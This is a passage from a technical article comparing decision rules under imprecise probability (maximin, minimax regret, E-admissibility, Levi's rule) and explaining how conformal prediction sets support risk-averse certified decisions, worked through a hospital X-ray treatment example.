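Another defence starts from preferences. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment about two urns, each holding 100 balls. Urn A has 50 black and 50 red balls, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A person wins $100 for correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability distribution can explain this, because black and red from urn B would both need a probability below one half.

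Gilboa and Schmeidler explain these choices with five axioms. Three are fairly standard: the agent can rank all options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The other two are more specific to uncertainty.

- Certainty independence: if the agent prefers f to g, they still do after mixing each with the same sure payoff in the same proportion.
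- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, a random mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

The urns show why uncertainty aversion is attractive. Betting on black or on red from urn B is equally good, but a person who tosses a fair coin to choose between the two bets has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. The independence axiom of standard expected utility theory is stronger because it applies to mixtures with any option, not just with sure payoffs. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the stronger axiom ignores this kind of hedging.

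They prove that an agent satisfies the five axioms if and only if the agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. So an agent who accepts all five axioms must also accept Γ-maximin. But the set in the theorem comes from the agent's preferences and need not contain every distribution on S. A doctor could accept the axioms and still use a much narrower set.

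One can also reject uncertainty aversion as a requirement of rationality, however common it is. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argued that the literature on ambiguity aversion fails to show that Ellsberg's choices are a rational response to ambiguity. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees and proposes that a rational agent should aim for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity.

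The dispute in the X-ray example depends entirely on treating the prediction set as certain to contain the true label. Under the coverage reading with α = 0.1, Additional Testing is E-admissible again. Levi's rule then picks it too, because it still has the highest worst case.

### Choosing at random

If the doctor is willing to randomise, the worst-case expected utility can be raised above 4. Suppose the doctor takes No Action with probability 4/9 and otherwise gives Antibiotics. The expected utility is 4/9 × 10 + 5/9 × 2 = 5.56 if the patient is healthy and 5/9 × 10 = 5.56 if the patient has pneumonia. No other mixture of the four actions has a higher worst case.

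Maximin and E-admissibility no longer conflict when mixtures count as actions, because the mixture with the highest worst case is always best under at least one distribution. This follows from the minimax theorem that also gives the test for E-admissibility. Here that distribution gives Normal a probability of 5/9, and under it No Action, Antibiotics and any mixture of the two all have an expected utility of 5.56. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms also support the mixture, because they treat hedging as an advantage. The objection that maximin picks an action that isn't best under any distribution therefore applies only to agents who don't randomise.

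However, a doctor who adopted maximin because each patient matters has no reason to want the lottery. As with the earlier mixture, it may leave a patient with pneumonia untreated. The figure of 5.56 is an average over the lottery, which no individual patient gets. The lottery improves the worst case in expectation, but the worst that can actually happen to a patient is worse.

The lottery is also hard to go through with. If it comes up No Action, the doctor faces the original problem again, and maximin again selects Additional Testing over an action with a worst case of 0. To get the 5.56, the doctor must follow the lottery's result even when it conflicts with maximin, the rule that led to the lottery. In health economics, randomising between strategies is often impossible, so Iskandar leaves out random mixtures unless the analyst lists them as strategies, and notes that adding them can change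 the value Γ-maximin achieves.

These reasons are weaker for a system that makes thousands of small, independent decisions, such as which of two adverts to show. The average outcome is what matters there, one unlucky draw does nobody serious harm, and a program will follow the lottery's result.

### Paying to avoid information

Γ-maximin has a further problem when the agent can learn something before choosing. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued against it on these grounds in a 2004 comparison with E-admissibility. As background, I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent with a single probability distribution never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before acting. After looking, the agent can choose the best action for each possible finding, which on average is at least as good as any single action chosen beforehand.

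*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example in which this fails for Γ-maximin. Urns X and Y contain 10 marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin flip determines which urn a marble is drawn from. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

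Without knowing which urn was selected, the agent gives black a probability of exactly one half, since any excess of black marbles in one urn means a shortage in the other. The bet has an expected value of 1, so the agent takes it. If the agent first learns that the marble comes from urn X, which could contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this widening of the probability range dilation. The expected value of the bet now ranges from −1 to 3, so under Γ-maximin the agent declines it and gets 0. The same happens with urn Y. An agent who foresees this expects 1 from not learning the urn and 0 from learning it, and will pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out.

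The same thing can happen in the X-ray example. Suppose records show that exactly half of the patients with S = {Normal, Pneumonia} are healthy. Antibiotics then has the highest expected utility, 6. A free blood test comes back high for half of these patients, but nobody knows whether a high result is a sign of pneumonia, health or neither. After either result, the chance that the patient is healthy could be anything from 0 to 1. Γ-maximin then picks Additional Testing, whose utility averages 5.5 across these patients. A doctor who follows Γ-maximin would therefore give up as much as 0.5 in utility to avoid seeing the blood test.

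E-admissibility does better than Γ-maximin, but not perfectly. Once the agent knows the urn, taking the bet and declining it are both E-admissible, so the agent can't predict which they will do. Learning is permissible, and so is paying a small amount not to learn. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits looking at free evidence, and they note that E-admissibility does too. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better, because all of them sometimes permit paying to avoid evidence, and they object to Γ-maximin because it sometimes requires such payment.

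The rules differ in which axiom they give up. Maximality and E-admissibility give up completeness, so they can leave two actions unranked. Γ-maximin ranks every pair of actions but violates independence. For example, an agent using it can prefer to decline a bet if the urn is X, and also if the urn is Y, but prefer to take the bet when it doesn't know which urn it is. Bradley and Steele show that an agent who ranks every pair and has reversals of this kind will pay to avoid information in some decision.

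Levi's two-step rule has the same problem. When both options are E-admissible, its second step compares their worst cases, which are −1 for the bet and 0 for declining. As with Γ-maximin, the agent declines after seeing either urn and will pay not to look. So the sequential argument supports E-admissibility only for an agent who leaves the final choice open, which someone who has to treat a patient can't do for long.

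A defender of Γ-maximin can reply that the agent should choose a whole plan before the evidence arrives and then stick to it. One available plan, "Take the bet whichever urn it is", is worth 1, so learning the urn can't make the agent worse off. Iskandar values information by comparing plans in this way, and proves that perfect information never has negative value under Γ-maximin. A hospital could similarly write "Antibiotics, whatever the blood test shows" into its protocol.

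Keeping to the plan is difficult when the rule, applied afresh, recommends something else. Bradley and Steele assume that agents can't commit themselves to a plan and must instead predict what they will later do. This assumption is reasonable for a doctor who makes each decision separately, but less so for software that applies a fixed policy.

The problem also arises in practice with conformal prediction. With 16 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the threshold is the highest of the 16 scores. If the hospital calibrates separately for clear and unclear images, with eight patients in each group, the required position is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9. There is no ninth score, so every prediction set must contain all four labels. Maximin then selects Additional Testing for everyone, with a floor of 4. Without the split, a patient with S = {Pneumonia} would get Antibiotics, with a floor of 10.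 A hospital that looks only at the floors would therefore prefer not to know which images are unclear. But the higher floor's guarantee is only marginal, so the floor may fail much more often for patients with unclear images.

### Actions that are never chosen

Minimax regret has a different weakness: an action can affect the choice without being chosen. Suppose the hospital forbids doctors from sending home anyone with S = {Normal, Pneumonia}, which rules out No Action. The best a healthy patient can now get is 4, from Additional Testing. The regret of Antibiotics falls from 8 to 2 for a healthy patient and stays at 0 for a patient with pneumonia. Additional Testing has a regret of 0 for a healthy patient and 3 for a patient with pneumonia, so minimax regret now picks Antibiotics.

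Removing No Action from the list changes the doctor's choice from Additional Testing to Antibiotics. In Denœux's investment example, adding a stock that pays 100 in one economic scenario and nothing in the other two changes which of the original stocks minimax regret selects.

Levi's rule has the same weakness, although the objection is usually raised against minimax regret. When No Action is unavailable, Additional Testing is E-admissible, because it is the best remaining action if the probability that the patient is healthy is above 0.6. It has a better worst case than Antibiotics, so Levi's rule picks it.

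| Rule | No Action available | No Action forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Additional Testing | Additional Testing |
| Minimax regret | Additional Testing | Antibiotics |
| Levi's two-step rule | Antibiotics | Additional Testing |

Maximin and Hurwicz's rule avoid this because they score each action on its own utilities. Denœux cites a theorem by Arrow and Hurwicz that supports this approach. Its first condition is that removing options should not change which of the remaining ones are chosen, as long as at least one chosen option remains. The other three are that relabelling actions or outcomes should not affect the choice, that deleting a duplicate outcome should not either, and that the rule should respect dominance. Together with some technical assumptions, these conditions imply that the choice depends only on each action's best and worst utility.

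Nehring disputes the condition about removing options, arguing that robust choice inherently depends on context and can legitimately violate such consistency conditions. This seems reasonable for regret, because giving a healthy patient antibiotics wastes much more if the patient could have gone home than if nobody is allowed to go home. But a hospital using minimax regret has to be careful about which actions it lists, because adding one that no doctor would ever use could change how patients are treated.

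### One unlikely label

Maximin gives every label in the set the same influence, however improbable it is. If S = {Pneumonia}, maximin picks Antibiotics, which is worth 10. If the hospital lowers α, the same patient's set may grow to {Normal, Pneumonia}, even with only a 3% chance that the patient is healthy. Maximin would then switch to Additional Testing, because Antibiotics is worth only 2 for a healthy patient, and the expected utility would fall from 9.76 to 6.91.

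Levi's rule would select Antibiotics for this patient, but only by luck. If the patient were 97% likely to be healthy, the set could be the same, and the rule would still select Antibiotics, with an expected utility of 2.24 compared with 9.7 for No Action. Iskandar likewise warns that Γ-maximin can be too conservative when the credal set is broad or contains extreme distributions.

One simple remedy is to treat the labels in S as equally likely. For S = {Normal, Pneumonia}, Antibiotics then has the highest average utility, at 6, compared with 5.5 for Additional Testing and 5 for No Action. But the result depends on how the model's designers divided up the labels. If they had split Normal into separate labels for healthy adults and healthy children, and both were in S, No Action would have the highest average, at 6.67. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because splitting a label this way doesn't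 change the worst case.

In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) suggest giving each outcome a degree of membership between 0 and 1 instead of classing it as possible or impossible. These degrees aren't probabilities and don't have to add up to 1. They multiply the utilities for each outcome by its degree and then apply the usual decision rules. They ask, among other things, that an outcome with a degree of zero have no effect, and that raising an outcome's degree never make the agent abandon an action that is best for that outcome. Weighted minimax regret always meets their conditions, but weighted maximin often does not.

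In the X-ray example, suppose Pneumonia has a degree of 1 and Normal a degree of 0.1. The weighted utilities for a healthy patient are then 0.2 for Antibiotics and 0.4 for Additional Testing. These are even further below the utilities for pneumonia than they were before weighting, so Normal still determines the worst case despite its low degree, and weighted maximin still picks Additional Testing. With weighted regret, the largest regret is 0.8 for Antibiotics and 3 for Additional Testing, so the rule picks Antibiotics, as it does whenever the degree for Normal is below 3/8. The doctor would need another source for these degrees, since a prediction set in effect gives every label a degree of either 0 or 1.

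## When is it optimal to assume the worst outcome in the set?

Although maximin can give an unlikely label too much influence, it is a good rule for an agent that wants to maximize the utility level its action will reach in, say, 90% of cases. Kiyani and colleagues prove that maximin is optimal in this sense for prediction sets, and Andrews and Chen prove a parallel result for confidence sets.

### Certificates and value at risk

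Kiyani and colleagues have the agent choose two things for each case x: an action a(x) and a utility level ν(x), which they call a certificate. The action must reach the certificate with probability at least 1 − α, and the agent wants the average certificate to be as high as possible:

maximise E[ν(X)] subject to P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

For a single patient with known probabilities, the best certificate is the highest value at risk that any action achieves. Value at risk, a standard measure in finance, here means the highest utility that an action reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. One example is the patient with probabilities of 0.50 for Pneumonia, 0.32 for COVID-19, 0.10 for Lung Opacity and 0.08 for Normal, with α = 0.1.

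| Action | Value at risk | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0 | 0.90 |
| Antibiotics | 3 | 6.52 |
| Quarantine | 3 | 5.26 |
| Additional Testing | 7 | 7.38 |

Additional Testing yields at least 7 unless the patient is healthy, which has a probability of only 8%. It is the best action by both expected utility and value at risk, but the two measures can disagree. If a patient has pneumonia with probability 85% and is otherwise healthy, Antibiotics has an expected utility of 8.8, compared with 6.55 for Additional Testing. But Antibiotics yields 10 with a probability of only 85%, so its value at risk is 2, which is lower than the 4 for Additional Testing. If the probability of pneumonia rises to 90%, the value at risk of Antibiotics increases to 10.

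The constraint averages over patients for the same reason that conformal coverage does. Averaging lets the doctor accept more failures for some patients and fewer for others. Suppose every patient either is healthy or has pneumonia. Half are 98% likely to be healthy, and the other half are 84% likely to have pneumonia. If the certificate had to hold with probability 90% for each patient, the doctor would choose No Action for the first group, with a certificate of 10, and Additional Testing for the second, with a certificate of 4, for an average of 7. Under the averaged constraint, the doctor can instead give the second group Antibiotics, with a certificate of 10. The certificates then hold for 98% of the first group and 84% of the second, which is 91% overall, and the average certificate is 10.

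### An agent who knows only the sets

Now suppose the doctor receives only a prediction set for each patient and knows only that the sets have marginal coverage of at least 1 − α. Many joint distributions of X-rays and conditions are compatible with this. Kiyani and colleagues score a policy under each distribution by the highest average certificate it can support, then judge the policy by its lowest score. Their Proposition 2.2 states that, for α below one half, maximin is the best policy on this measure, which makes it minimax optimal.

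This is because an opponent who saw the doctor's policy before picking the distribution could give every patient the same X-ray x and the condition in C(x) that is worst for the action the policy chooses. This distribution meets the coverage requirement, since the set always contains the true condition. No certificate above the action's utility under that condition can hold, and that utility is at most the maximin value of C(x), which is the highest worst-case utility any action can achieve over C(x). The opponent could also choose the x whose set has the lowest maximin value, so no policy can be sure of a score above that lowest value.

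Maximin reaches this limit. The maximin value of each set can serve as the certificate under every compatible distribution, because the utility can fall below it only when the set misses the true condition. The average certificate can't be below the lowest maximin value. (The proof doesn't use the condition that α is below one half.)

The proposition is weaker than it sounds, because a single set determines the lowest score. If the predictor sometimes returns {Normal, Pneumonia}, the lowest maximin value is 4. A doctor who ignores the sets and orders Additional Testing for everyone also gets at least 4, so this policy is minimax optimal too. But when S = {Pneumonia} and the set is right, testing everyone gives the patient a utility of 7, while maximin gives 10.

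A better argument for maximin is based on comparing certificates one set at a time. An action's worst utility over the set is a valid certificate for that action, and maximin picks the action with the highest certificate. So for every patient, maximin gives the doctor the highest certificate that can be read off that patient's set in this way. Andrews and Chen make this argument for confidence sets.

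### An agent who knows the whole distribution

Kiyani and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2.3 that, for this objective, an agent who sees only well-designed sets can do as well as one who knows the probability of every condition for every patient. The highest average certificate that any policy can achieve with full knowledge of these probabilities equals the highest average maximin value that any sets with marginal coverage of 1 − α can achieve.

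The key step turns a policy and its certificates into sets. For each patient, collect the conditions for which the action would reach the certificate:

C(x) = {y : u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x)}.

The true condition is in C(x) exactly when the certificate holds, so these sets have coverage of at least 1 − α. The original action's worst utility over C(x) is at least ν(x), and the maximin action's is at least as high. The average maximin value is therefore no lower than the original policy's average certificate.

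Suppose the doctor chooses Antibiotics for the patient in the table, with a certificate of 3. Antibiotics has a utility of at least 3 for Pneumonia, COVID-19 and Lung Opacity, which have a total probability of 0.92. Across these three conditions, the lowest utility is 3 for Antibiotics and 7 for Additional Testing. Maximin therefore chooses Additional Testing, which raises the certificate from 3 to 7 without reducing coverage. Repeating the procedure with Additional Testing and a certificate of 7 gives the same three conditions and the same action.

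If a certificate is higher than any utility the chosen action can yield, C(x) is empty. The proof then adds a label for which some action has the highest utility in the table. Adding it can't reduce coverage, and it makes the maximin value as high as any certificate could be.

To turn sets into a policy, the agent takes the maximin action for each set and uses that action's lowest utility over the set as the certificate. This certificate can hold even when the set doesn't contain the true condition. If S = {Pneumonia, COVID-19} and the patient turns out to have a lung opacity, Additional Testing yields 10, which is above its certificate of 7. For the patient in the table, this set contains the true condition with probability 0.82, while the certificate holds with probability 0.92. Kiyani and colleagues write the two probabilities as equal at this point in their proof, but in general the certificate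 is at least as likely to hold as the set is to contain the true condition. This inequality is enough for the theorem, and Simeone uses it to prove the step.

Simeone also gives a version for a single case with known probabilities. An action's value at risk is its highest worst-case utility across all sets with probability at least 1 − α. For the patient in the table, three sets have a probability of at least 0.9. The worst-case utility of Additional Testing is 7 over {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity}, and 4 over both {Normal, Pneumonia, COVID-19} and the set of all four labels, so its value at risk is 7.

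Kiyani and colleagues conclude that prediction sets contain all the information a risk-averse agent needs. This is true of the optimal sets, but the proof constructs them from the optimal actions and certificates, so whoever builds them must already know the utilities and probabilities. A message naming the action and its certificate would help the doctor just as much. The practical advantage of sets is that a hospital can calibrate their coverage on data, and Kiyani and colleagues base an algorithm on this.

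The theorem assumes that the action doesn't affect the outcome, which is reasonable when the outcome is the patient's current condition. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the approach to outcomes that do depend on the action, such as whether the patient recovers. Each action then has its own prediction set, and the agent compares actions by the worst case in each one's set.

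### Certified decisions

Andrews and Chen, who revised their paper in October 2026, study an analyst who recommends an action whose loss depends on an unknown quantity θ, such as the average effect of a job training programme. The analyst sees data D, recommends an action δ(D) and reports an upper bound R(D) on its loss. The pair is a certified decision if

P(L(δ(D), θ) ≤ R(D)) ≥ 1 − α

for every combination of θ and data distribution that the analyst's model allows. Here θ is fixed and the probability is over repeated samples of the data. In Kiyani and colleagues' problem, the outcome itself is random and the probability covers both cases and outcomes.

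One certified decision weakly dominates another if, for every level r, its bound is no more likely to be r or higher. Andrews and Chen prove that for any certified decision, there is a minimax decision over some confidence set that weakly dominates it. The proof inverts the certificate:

1. Start with any certified decision (δ, R), and collect every value of θ for which L(δ(D), θ) ≤ R(D).
2. The true θ is in this set exactly when the bound holds. The set therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α, which makes it a confidence set.
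3. Over this set, the largest loss of δ(D) is at most R(D). Replace δ(D) with the action whose largest loss is smallest, and report that loss as the new bound.

The new bound is at most R(D) whatever the data are. (If no action attains the minimum, the analyst can choose one that comes as close to it as they like.) The result therefore applies to anyone who prefers tighter bounds, whereas Kiyani and colleagues consider only the average certificate. Andrews and Chen credit Kiyani and colleagues with the earlier result, say they developed their own independently, and note that both arguments rest on this inversion.

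The theorem rules out some existing methods. Suppose programme A raises incomes by an estimated 10 units (standard error 3) and programme B by 9 units (standard error 1). Going two standard errors below each estimate gives lower bounds of 4 and 7, which both hold with probability of about 95% if the estimates are independent and normally distributed. An analyst who picks the programme with the higher estimate and then reports its lower bound will recommend A and certify a gain of 4, whereas one who applies minimax to the same confidence set will recommend B and certify a gain of 7.

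Andrews and Chen find an example in data from Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes. They subtract a price penalty from each model's score. Among non-proprietary models, GLM 5.3 then had the highest estimated score, but its standard error was much larger than Mimo 2.5's. Methods that choose the model with the highest lower bound recommended Mimo 2.5 and certified a higher score than methods that must recommend the model with the highest estimate. In most of the other comparisons, all the methods recommended the same model.

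### The theorems allow bad sets

The sets can be valid without depending on the X-ray. For example, a procedure can return all four labels with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise. When it returns all four labels, maximin selects Additional Testing, with a certificate of 4. This too is a minimax decision over a valid set, so the theorems give no reason to reject it. When the set is empty, the bound on the loss can be minus infinity, so Andrews and Chen note that no certified decision can dominate a trivial one of this kind unless the comparison excludes bounds below the smallest achievable loss.

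A best set is known in one special case. The unknown θ must be a single number, the loss must never rise as θ rises, and there must be a uniformly most accurate lower bound, meaning that no other valid lower bound is less likely to fall short of θ by any given amount. Suppose the estimated effect of a training programme is normally distributed with a known standard error. At α = 5%, the best certified decision is to adopt the programme if the estimate is more than 1.64 standard errors above zero.

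If the analyst measures loss as regret, this special case does not apply. Under minimax regret over the usual two-sided interval, the analyst adopts the programme whenever the estimate is above zero, whatever α is. The completeness theorem covers both ways of measuring loss, so it does not determine which one the analyst should use.

Kiyani and colleagues' objective ranks sets by their average maximin value, but this can favor sets that usually miss the true condition in difficult cases. Suppose nine patients in ten are certainly healthy, while for the tenth all four conditions are equally likely. The healthy patients get No Action with a certificate of 10, which never fails. For the difficult patient, the doctor can choose any action and issue a certificate of 10, because every action is worth 10 for one of the conditions. That certificate holds only a quarter of the time, but the certificates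 hold for 92.5% of patients overall, and their average is 10, the highest possible.

A certificate of 4 for Additional Testing would be certain to hold for the difficult patient but would lower the average to 9.4. With the certificate at 10, Additional Testing and No Action score the same on the objective, even though their expected utilities for this patient are 7.25 and 2.75. Kiyani and colleagues cap certificates at the highest utility in the table. Without the cap, a doctor could promise such patients any utility.

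A low overall failure rate can also hide a high failure rate for one action. In the earlier example with two equal groups, the certificate fails for 16% of the patients who get Antibiotics and 2% of those who get No Action, so the overall failure rate is 9%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the certificate to hold with probability at least 1 − α within each group of patients who receive the same action.

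Under this stricter condition, only one direction of Theorem 2.3 holds. If the sets have the required coverage among the patients for whom maximin picks each action, the resulting policy meets the condition. But turning a policy into sets may not work, because maximin can change the action, as it did when it replaced Antibiotics with Additional Testing. The patient then counts towards the new action's coverage, which may fall below the required level. Zhu and colleagues point out that the best policy may therefore be better than any policy their sets can produce.

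### What value at risk ignores

An agent who wants the highest expected utility needs more than a set. Simeone shows that the outcome probabilities are sufficient for such an agent, while the optimal set is sufficient only for one who maximises value at risk. If an agent who wants the highest expected utility has to work from a set, the decision rule must also account for outcomes outside it. Wang and Dobriban find that this matters most when a few outcomes have very large losses.

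Value at risk ignores how bad the remaining outcomes are. Suppose a patient has pneumonia with probability 92% and is otherwise healthy. Giving antibiotics has a value at risk of 10 and an expected utility of 9.36. Now suppose antibiotics are dangerous for healthy patients, so the utility of giving them to a healthy patient falls from 2 to −1,000. The expected utility drops to −70.8, but the value at risk is still 10. Maximin over the set {Pneumonia}, which has a probability of 92%, still picks antibiotics.

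Conditional value at risk, the average utility over the worst fraction α of outcomes, would reflect the change, falling from 3.6 to −798 for this patient. Kiyani and colleagues say this measure is beyond the scope of their work, and Zhu and colleagues leave it to future research.

The problem is less serious when utilities have known limits. In the X-ray table they run from 0 to 10, so a failed certificate can exceed the actual utility by at most 10. With α = 0.1, the average utility is then at most 1 below the average certificate. Andrews and Chen give an equivalent bound for losses between 0 and 1 and use certificates to decide whether to accept a recommendation.

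For losses without an upper limit, they use E-certificates, which require the loss divided by the bound to be at most 1 on average, so a large loss counts in proportion to its size. They prove a similar completeness theorem for them, using e-values instead of confidence sets. An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

An E-certificate can be lower than an ordinary certificate without giving a stronger guarantee. For the regret from choosing the top model on Arena, before adjusting for price, Andrews and Chen report an E-certificate of 7.29 points and an ordinary 95% certificate of 20.45. The regret exceeds the ordinary certificate at most 5% of the time. It may exceed the E-certificate more often, and the E-certificate ensures only that there is at most a 5% chance of the regret reaching 20 times the bound, which is about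 146 points here.

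## How should the set be built when the decision is known?

Any prediction sets with the required coverage give maximin a valid certificate, but the certificate can be low if the sets were built without considering the decision. A hospital that knows its treatments and their utilities can tailor the sets to them. Most conformal methods aim for small sets instead, and smaller sets can lead to worse treatment.

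### When smaller sets are worse

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have an unclear X-ray, with probabilities of 0.50 for Normal, 0.40 for Pneumonia, 0.06 for COVID-19 and 0.04 for Lung Opacity. For the other half, the probabilities are 0.83 for Pneumonia and 0.17 for Normal. These probabilities are correct, and the hospital wants 90% coverage.

Kiyani and colleagues point out that a method gets the smallest sets on average by including every label whose probability is above a fixed threshold. At this hospital, the threshold has to be low enough that every patient gets the set {Normal, Pneumonia}, which contains the true label 95% of the time. Maximin then picks Additional Testing for every patient, with a certificate of 4.

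Suppose the hospital gives the unclear patients all four labels and the others only {Pneumonia}. The average size rises to 2.5 labels, and coverage is 91.5%. The unclear patients lose nothing, because Additional Testing is worth at least 4 whatever they have. The others now get Antibiotics, with a certificate of 10, and their expected utility increases from 6.49 to 8.64.

This works because, with this utility table, maximin picks Additional Testing for every set with two or more labels, and if one of those labels is Normal, the worst-case utility is 4 regardless of the others. Adding COVID-19 and Lung Opacity to {Normal, Pneumonia} therefore increases coverage without changing the action or its worst-case utility. The hospital can use the extra coverage to give one-label sets to patients who gain a lot from them.

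*Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for building sets suited to their later use. The user assigns a loss to every possible set, and the method is designed to keep the average loss low while still reaching the target coverage. If each label adds a fixed amount to the loss, such as the price of a follow-up test, the ideal sets contain the labels with the highest ratio of probability to added loss. For more complicated losses, a greedy algorithm adds one label at a time.

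In one example, a patient had squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The standard conformal set contained nine diagnoses, some benign and some malignant. When the set was built with a penalty for each disease category it included, it contained five diagnoses, all from one malignant family. In some experiments, the average penalty fell by 60–75%.

A doctor may find such a set easier to use, but as Kiyani and colleagues point out, it still doesn't determine a treatment. They add that the maximin value generally lacks the mathematical structure these algorithms need.

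### The best certificate at each level of coverage

Risk-averse calibration (RAC), the method that Kiyani and colleagues propose, starts from the treatments. It assumes that the doctor will use maximin, which is the right rule for an agent who wants high certificates, and it looks for the sets with the highest average certificate. (Wang and Dobriban design sets for expected loss instead.)

RAC first asks what certificate a patient x could have if the set had to contain the true condition with probability t. Let θ(x, t) be the highest utility that any action reaches with probability at least t, and let a(x, t) be the action that reaches it. The best set is then

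C(x, t) = {y : u(a(x, t), y) ≥ θ(x, t)}.

No other set with coverage of at least t has a higher maximin value. This is Simeone's single-case result with t in place of 1 − α.

For the unclear patient, the actions reach these utility levels:

| Action | Utility level and probability of reaching it |
|---|---|
| No Action | 10 (0.50), 1 (0.54), 0 (1.00) |
| Antibiotics | 10 (0.40), 4 (0.44), 3 (0.50), 2 (1.00) |
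| Quarantine | 10 (0.06), 4 (0.10), 3 (0.50), 2 (1.00) |
| Additional Testing | 10 (0.04), 8 (0.10), 7 (0.50), 4 (1.00) |

If t is at most 0.5, the best certificate is 10, from No Action, and the set is {Normal}. If t is above 0.5, No Action has a certificate of only 1, so the best certificate is 4, from Additional Testing, and the set contains all four labels. θ therefore drops directly from 10 to 4, and there is no reason to give this patient any coverage between 0.5 and 1.

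### Dividing coverage among patients

The sets have to be right with probability 1 − α on average, so RAC can choose a different coverage t(x) for each patient. It solves

maximise E[θ(X, t(X))] subject to E[t(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a single number β is enough to solve this problem. Each patient gets the coverage s that maximises θ(x, s) + βs. *Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC)*, a blog post about the method, calls β a "price of coverage". With a higher β, RAC gives more coverage but lower certificates. The right β brings average coverage to the target.

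The unclear patient scores 10 + 0.5β with coverage of 0.5, and 4 + β with coverage of 1. The scores are equal at β = 12, because moving to full coverage lowers the certificate by 6 and raises coverage by 0.5, or 12 units of certificate per unit of coverage. The patient gets {Normal} and No Action when β is below 12, and all four labels and Additional Testing when it is above 12.

For the patients with a 0.83 chance of pneumonia, switching from {Pneumonia} to all four labels lowers the certificate by 6 units and raises coverage by only 0.17, so the switch happens at β = 35.3. Any β between 12 and 35.3 therefore produces the better sets described earlier, with all four labels for the unclear patients and {Pneumonia} for the rest.

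Other patients can have an intermediate step. Here are the sets for three forecasts, with probabilities in the order Normal, Pneumonia, COVID-19 and Lung Opacity.

| Forecast | Low β | Medium β | High β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.06, 0.04 | {Normal}, up to 12 | none | all four, above 12 |
| 0.08, 0.50, 0.32, 0.10 | {Pneumonia}, up to 7.1 | all except Normal, 7.1 to 37.5 | all four, above 37.5 |
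| 0.30, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 | {Normal}, up to 7.5 | all except Normal, 7.5 to 10 | all four, above 10 |

In the last row, Normal is in the set when β is low, leaves it as β rises, and comes back when β is high. Split conformal prediction can't produce this pattern, because its sets only gain labels as the threshold loosens. Kiyani and colleagues give this as a reason that thresholding a score is not enough to get the best certificates.

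With this utility table, the formula can produce only seven sets: the four single labels, {COVID-19, Lung Opacity}, all except Normal, and all four. It never produces {Normal, Pneumonia}, because adding the two missing labels would not lower the utility.

### Patients who get little coverage

RAC only has to meet the coverage target on average, so it can give some patients far less coverage than the target. Suppose that at another hospital, nine in ten patients are healthy with probability 0.98, and one in ten is an unclear patient like the one above. If all of them get {Normal}, coverage is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 93.2%, above the 90% target. RAC therefore sends everyone home with a certificate of 10, even though coverage for the unclear patients is only 50%.

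Half of the unclear patients are ill, so for them the certificate fails half the time. At the first hospital, a patient with the same forecast would have had further tests, because the treatment depends on which other patients come to the hospital.

In this case RAC is less cautious than an agent who maximises expected utility. For the unclear patient, Additional Testing has an expected utility of 5.68 and No Action has 5.04, so the expected-utility agent orders the test. RAC selects No Action because this raises the average certificate without exceeding the permitted failure rate.

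Ordinary conformal sets can also have low coverage for patients whose condition is unclear, and at this hospital they would be the same as RAC's sets. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, RAC is designed to lower coverage where doing so increases the certificate most, which is often for these patients.

If one patient in five is unclear, coverage is 88.4% when β is below 12 and 98.4% when it is above 12, so no β gives exactly 90%. Kiyani and colleagues break such ties by adding a little random noise to the probabilities. Here that would give about 16% of the unclear patients all four labels and the rest {Normal}, so patients with the same forecast would get different treatments by chance.

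A hospital can guard against this by requiring that the coverage target be met separately in each group it defines in advance, such as clear and unclear images. Kiyani and colleagues say that most of their theory extends to such groups. The hospital can also restrict RAC to coverage levels above some minimum, say 0.8. But this relies on the model's own probabilities, so it protects patients with unclear images only when those probabilities reflect the uncertainty.

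### Calibrating β

In practice, the hospital has only a model's estimates of the probabilities. RAC uses these estimates to compute θ, the actions, and the sets, and then chooses β with calibration data.

1. Take one possible label y for the new patient and pretend that it is the true one.
2. Find the lowest β at which the sets contain the true label for at least a share 1 − α of all n + 1 cases, counting the new patient.
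3. Put y in the new patient's final set if the set built with this β contains y.
4. Repeat for every other label.

With 19 calibration patients and α = 0.1, at least 18 of the 20 sets, including the new patient's, must be right. If at least 18 of the calibration patients' sets are right at some β, that β qualifies whatever the new patient's label is. If only 17 are right, it qualifies only if the new patient's set contains y.

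When y is the true label, all 20 cases are used in the same way to choose β, so exchangeability guarantees 90% coverage, as in split conformal prediction. A bad model doesn't affect this guarantee, but it can lead to poor treatments and low certificates, because RAC uses the model's probabilities to choose the actions.

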